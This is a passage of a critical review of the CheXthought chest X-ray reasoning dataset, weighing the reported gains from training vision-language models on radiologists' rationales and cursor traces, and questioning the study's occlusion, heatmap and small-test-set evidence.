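The general-purpose models were weakest on location, particularly when the X-ray showed disease. GPT 5.2 scored 4.20 for location on normal X-rays and 3.42 on abnormal ones.

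The human readers had an advantage in the comparison because they could consult the original report and the panel had reviewed their rationales, whereas the models had only the image. The ratings are therefore good evidence that CheXthought's rationales are accurate enough to train on, but weaker evidence that a radiologist working from the image alone would beat these models by the same margin.

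### The same images with different labels

To find out what the labels add, Sharma and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They used the same X-rays for all four versions but different text for each. They then tested the models on 300 X-rays from the NIH and 300 from MIMIC-CXR. Half of each set was normal.

| Training text | Accuracy, all | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | Normal X-rays | Abnormal X-rays |
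|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales and traces | 62.7% | 66.3% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 54.3% |
| Rationales alone | 52.3% | 64.3% | 40.3% | 55.7% | 49.0% |
| Hospital reports | 50.5% | 57.7% | 43.3% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT 5.2's rationales | 25.0% | 28.3% | 21.7% | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| None (original model) | 40.3% | 51.0% | 29.7% | 76.3% | 4.3% |

The overall figures hardly support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that rationales improve diagnosis compared with reports. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the model that learned from reports did better on MIMIC-CXR. For diagnosis alone, thousands of hours of spoken reasoning improved very little here on the reports that hospitals already have.

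Adding the traces produced a larger gain, 10.4 points. About four fifths of that gain came from fewer false alarms on normal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, which come from one hospital. Accuracy on those X-rays rose from 35.3 to 68.7 percent. On the NIH images, the traces added only 2 points overall.

It is also unclear whether the positions in the traces caused the improvement. No version was trained on rationales with random coordinates, so adding any coordinates, even random ones, may have changed how the model worded its answers. That could affect the score, because a program extracted the findings by searching each answer for set patterns of words.

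The strangest result came from training on GPT 5.2's rationales, which cut the model's accuracy on normal X-rays from 76.3 to 33.0 percent even though radiologists had given such rationales an average of 4.14 out of 5. Invented findings in the training examples may have taught the model to invent its own, or the extraction program may have misread the model's style. One result with one generator is not enough to reject synthetic rationales in general. MedGemma 1.5, which had no CheXthought training, scored 58.5 percent, not significantly below the best version.

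Human rationales improved the explanations. On the NIH images, radiologists rated the original model 3.53 for the absence of invented findings, and the rating rose to 4.69 after the model was trained on rationales alone. On MIMIC-CXR, it rose from 3.00 to 4.36. These ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show that the written reasons determined the diagnosis.

### Small test sets and one reader's report

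Each test set had only about 25 X-rays for each of six diseases. The version with rationales and traces detected 81 percent of the NIH cases of atelectasis, with a confidence interval of 65 to 96 percent. On MIMIC-CXR, it detected 4 percent of pneumonia cases, probably one out of 25, while the version that learned from reports detected 80 percent.

Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may mostly reflect differences in wording. Software extracted the reference labels for both test sets from the original reports, each of which usually gives one radiologist's opinion. A model trained on reports also learns when radiologists write "pneumonia". CheXthought's readers hedged in 78 percent of the rationales that mentioned pneumonia, so a model trained on those rationales may describe the same patch of lung as a consolidation that could be pneumonia. A panel of radiologists could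 reread the test images to determine whether the model missed the disease or named it differently.

The same reference affects what CheXthought can show about good reading habits. Readers whose traces covered the most zones agreed with the original report 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for those who covered the fewest. Searching more of the image may prevent mistakes, but readers who took longer also had more opportunity to consult the report.

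### Hiding the evidence

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the models depended on the image by blacking out the region where each disease should be visible. The version with rationales and traces still reported the disease in 4 percent of cases and the version with rationales alone in 6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original model still reported it in 19.6 percent of cases and MedGemma 1.5 in 47.4 percent.

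This suggests that rationales made the model depend more on the relevant region, and it is the best evidence in the study that training on expert reasoning can improve more than style. But the test had no control with a black box of equal area elsewhere in the image. A model that stops reporting disease whenever an image contains a black box would score a perfect zero. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in its own audit.

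Black is also a poor choice for masking a pneumothorax, because air in the chest looks dark on an X-ray. MedGemma still reported a pneumothorax in 75 percent of the blacked-out cases, and it may have misclassified some of the black boxes as trapped air.

Sharma and colleagues also asked each model to interpret an X-ray without supplying one. Every model described findings every time, including the versions that had learned from CheXthought. A fluent rationale is therefore no evidence that the model received an image. This result doesn't prove that the models ignore an image when they have one, and the occlusion results suggest that they don't. Inventing findings for a missing image is also avoidable, since Lotfinia and colleagues found that Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present when it had no image.

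### Heatmaps that did not follow the traces

If training on traces taught a model to examine X-rays as radiologists do, its heatmaps should resemble the traces. Sharma and colleagues computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for 300 new X-rays and compared them with the readers' traces. The mean correlation was 0.083 for the model trained on rationales alone and −0.004 for the model also trained on traces. With traces added, the correlation rose for consolidation and atelectasis but fell for five other findings, including pneumothorax. Both means are so close to zero that neither model's heatmaps usefully resembled the traces.

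Sharma and colleagues infer that the traces changed the model's behaviour without giving it a human-like way of searching. That may be right, since the model learned the traces as coordinates in text, and this training doesn't directly reward a change in which pixels the diagnosis depends on. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, trained a model, GazeX, on eye-tracking data. The gaze positions it produces correlate with those of radiologists at about 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.44 for a baseline. But those positions are part of the model's output, like a written rationale, and need not reflect what its diagnosis depends on.

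The heatmaps may also be at fault. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Grad-CAM and ten other methods on X-rays for which they had confirmed, by editing the image, that the model's answer depended on the region marked by the expert. None of the methods reliably found that region.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap might not match the traces, because a trace covers everything the reader checked, including healthy lung, while a heatmap should mark only what affected the prediction. A better test would hide the places where readers lingered and compare the effect with that of hiding control regions.

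### Traces as hints, and predicted disagreement

Traces can also help a model without training. Sharma and colleagues converted them to text and added them to the question as a hint about where to look. Narrow traces, which stayed near the centre of the chest, worked best overall. Among abnormal X-rays on which the original Qwen model had found nothing correct, these hints led it to a correct finding in 70 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for random points. Among normal X-rays on which it had reported findings that weren't there, the hints corrected the error in 83 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for random points.

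Although the hints added roughly 29 false findings across the 98 normal X-rays that the model had got right, they corrected its readings of about 43 of the 52 it had got wrong, which is still a net gain. But a hint is useful in practice only if it is available before a radiologist has read the image. If the traces came from people who had read the same X-rays, the traces may have revealed part of the answer, and a hospital would already have a diagnosis by the time it had a trace.

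Because several people read each X-ray, Sharma and colleagues could also train a model to predict how much readers would disagree. It predicted an average disagreement rate of 36.0 percent, close to the observed 31.8 percent. But it predicted the most disagreement for "no finding", on which readers disagreed least, and the correlation between predicted and observed rates across the nine categories was about −0.3. A constant prediction of 32 percent would have been more accurate for most categories, so these results don't yet support using the model to decide which X-rays need a second reader.

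### Rare findings and other kinds of scan

Even a set of 103,592 rationales includes few examples of uncommon diseases. "No finding" and an enlarged heart account for about 60 percent of the mentions that Sharma and colleagues matched to their 14 categories. Readers mentioned nodules, masses and similar lung lesions 347 times. They mentioned enlarged lymph nodes 41 times, which is about once in 2,500 rationales. At that rate, collecting 1,000 such mentions would take about 2.5 million rationales and 290,000 hours. For rare diseases, it therefore matters more to search reports for suitable X-rays first than to recruit more readers.

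CheXthought also can't show whether the same method would work for other kinds of image. A chest X-ray is a single picture that a reader can talk through in a few minutes, but a CT scan may have hundreds of slices, and a microscope slide is too large to view in detail all at once. Explaining either aloud would probably take longer, and a cursor trace would also have to record which slice or magnification the reader was viewing.

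Published articles are a cheaper source of reasoning about many kinds of image. *OpenMedReason* (Dolatabadi, 2026) describes about 450,000 questions and answers about scans, microscope images, photographs and charts, with reasoning drawn mainly from scientific articles. Training on them improved a model's accuracy on questions about medical images by an average of 20 percent. Articles may cover rare diseases better than a hospital's routine X-rays do, because doctors often publish unusual cases. But they usually know the diagnosis before they write, so the text may explain why it was correct without recording the doubts and alternatives that CheXthought's readers described.
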